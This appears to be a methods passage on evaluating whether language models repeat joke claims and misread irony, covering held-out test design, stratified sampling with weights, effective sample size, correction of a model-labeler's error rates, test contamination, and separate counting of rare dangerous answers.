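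The test questions should come from joke posts. For example, if a parody claims that a dishwasher seals cast iron, the question is how to care for a cast-iron pan, and the score is the share of answers that recommend the dishwasher. Models should answer without a list of options. Half of the joke posts should stay out of every model's training text. If a model gives the joke's answer as often for those posts as for the ones it trained on, it is probably guessing or learned the claim elsewhere.

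Answers that repeat a joke may be rare. If the unlabeled model repeats a joke on 1 percent of questions and the labeled model on 0.5 percent, a test needs about 4,700 questions per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, assuming the two sets of answers are independent. Repeating each joke many times in the training text would make the effect easier to measure but would exaggerate how often it occurs in practice.

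### Finding enough ironic comments

If 2 percent of comments are ironic, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 ironic ones, too few to measure a model's error rate on irony precisely. If the model misreads 5 of the 20, its true error rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 47 percent. Averages over all comments can also hide an effect that is limited to a few of them. When Xenos and colleagues gave an automatic toxicity scorer the parent comment, its average error over 10,000 random comments did not visibly improve, but it did improve on comments whose human ratings had changed substantially with context. The earlier *Toxicity Detection* (2020) found that context affected human labels for only 5.2 percent of comments, and suggested that the effect might be larger for sarcasm.

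The solution is to sample more comments from places where irony is common, then weight each judged comment by the number of comments it stands for. The invented example below uses a site with one million comments and a sample of 1,000.

| | Joke communities | Political communities | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on the site | 10,000 | 100,000 | 890,000 |
| Comments judged | 300 | 300 | 400 |
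| Weight of each judged comment | 33.3 | 333.3 | 2,225 |
| Ironic comments found | 210 | 12 | 4 |
| Estimated ironic comments on the site | 7,000 | 4,000 | 8,900 |
| Ironic comments the model took seriously | 63 | 3 | 2 |
| Estimate for the site | 2,100 | 1,000 | 4,450 |

In the sample, 226 comments (22.6 percent) are ironic. Weighting the sample to represent the whole site gives an estimate of 19,900 ironic comments out of a million, or 2 percent. The model misread 68 of the 226 ironic comments in the sample, or 30 percent. With weighting, the estimate is 7,550 misread out of 19,900, or 38 percent.

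The larger number of ironic comments gives a good estimate for the joke communities, where the error rate is 30 percent with a margin of about 6 points. It helps much less for the whole site, because the four ironic comments from ordinary communities account for 45 percent of the weight. A standard measure of this problem is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*²

Here *w* is the weight of each ironic comment. The result is about 19, no better than the 20 in a simple random sample.

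A sarcasm detector can help find more irony in the ordinary communities. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at the image-sharing site Pinterest. Posts with higher risk scores are more likely to be sampled, but the scores are never used to label them, and every post has some chance of selection. In the example, a detector that is right about 85 percent of the time on both ironic and sincere comments would flag about 140,000 of the 890,000 ordinary comments. Judging 300 flagged comments and 100 unflagged ones should turn up about 16 ironic comments instead of 4. The unflagged sample has to be large enough to measure what the detector misses, since each of its 100 comments would represent about 7,500 unflagged comments.

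Dobi and colleagues also weight posts by how many times people viewed them. A search company could similarly weight each comment by the number of answers that used it, because a joke that appears in 10,000 answers matters more than one that appears in none.

If a model replaces the human judges, its false alarms can distort a low rate. Suppose it catches 90 percent of ironic comments and wrongly flags 1 percent of sincere ones. At a true rate of 2 percent, it would report 0.9 × 2 + 0.01 × 98, or 2.78 percent. Dobi and colleagues give a correction:

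true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (share caught − false-alarm rate)

This gives (2.78 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 2 percent. The correction assumes that errors are equally common everywhere. When Yue and Vance applied the same kind of correction to Haiku's labels, the false rise in toxicity with depth more than doubled, because Haiku's errors increased with depth. They recommend using the model's labels to choose which comments people should label, then correcting the estimate with the human labels. In their simulations, about 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's result.

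### Other ways to miss the problem

Benchmarks that contain no irony can't detect the loss of context. A pipeline could remove every community name and still do well on TruthfulQA and on the general tests used in choosing single comments for Dolma.

Memorized test items cause a different error. Training data that includes news from after May 2024 probably contains reports that the pizza glue advice was a joke, so a model's correct answer about glue shows little about how it handles unfamiliar jokes. The SARC comments have been public since 2017, so a model may have been trained on them with their "/s" markers. Developers can avoid this problem by using newly written jokes or posts from after the model's training data ends. If they have to use older posts, they can change the objects and quantities, and check whether the model can complete the original post from its first half.

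An average score can also hide rare but dangerous answers. Suppose that, on a test of 10,000 questions, removing the context lets a system fit in more passages and answer 20 more trivia questions correctly, but makes it give dangerous answers to 10 questions it used to get right. Its accuracy still rises by 0.1 percentage points. Dangerous answers therefore need a separate count. Even if 1,000 test answers contain none, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or about 3,000 a day for a service that gives a million answers a day.
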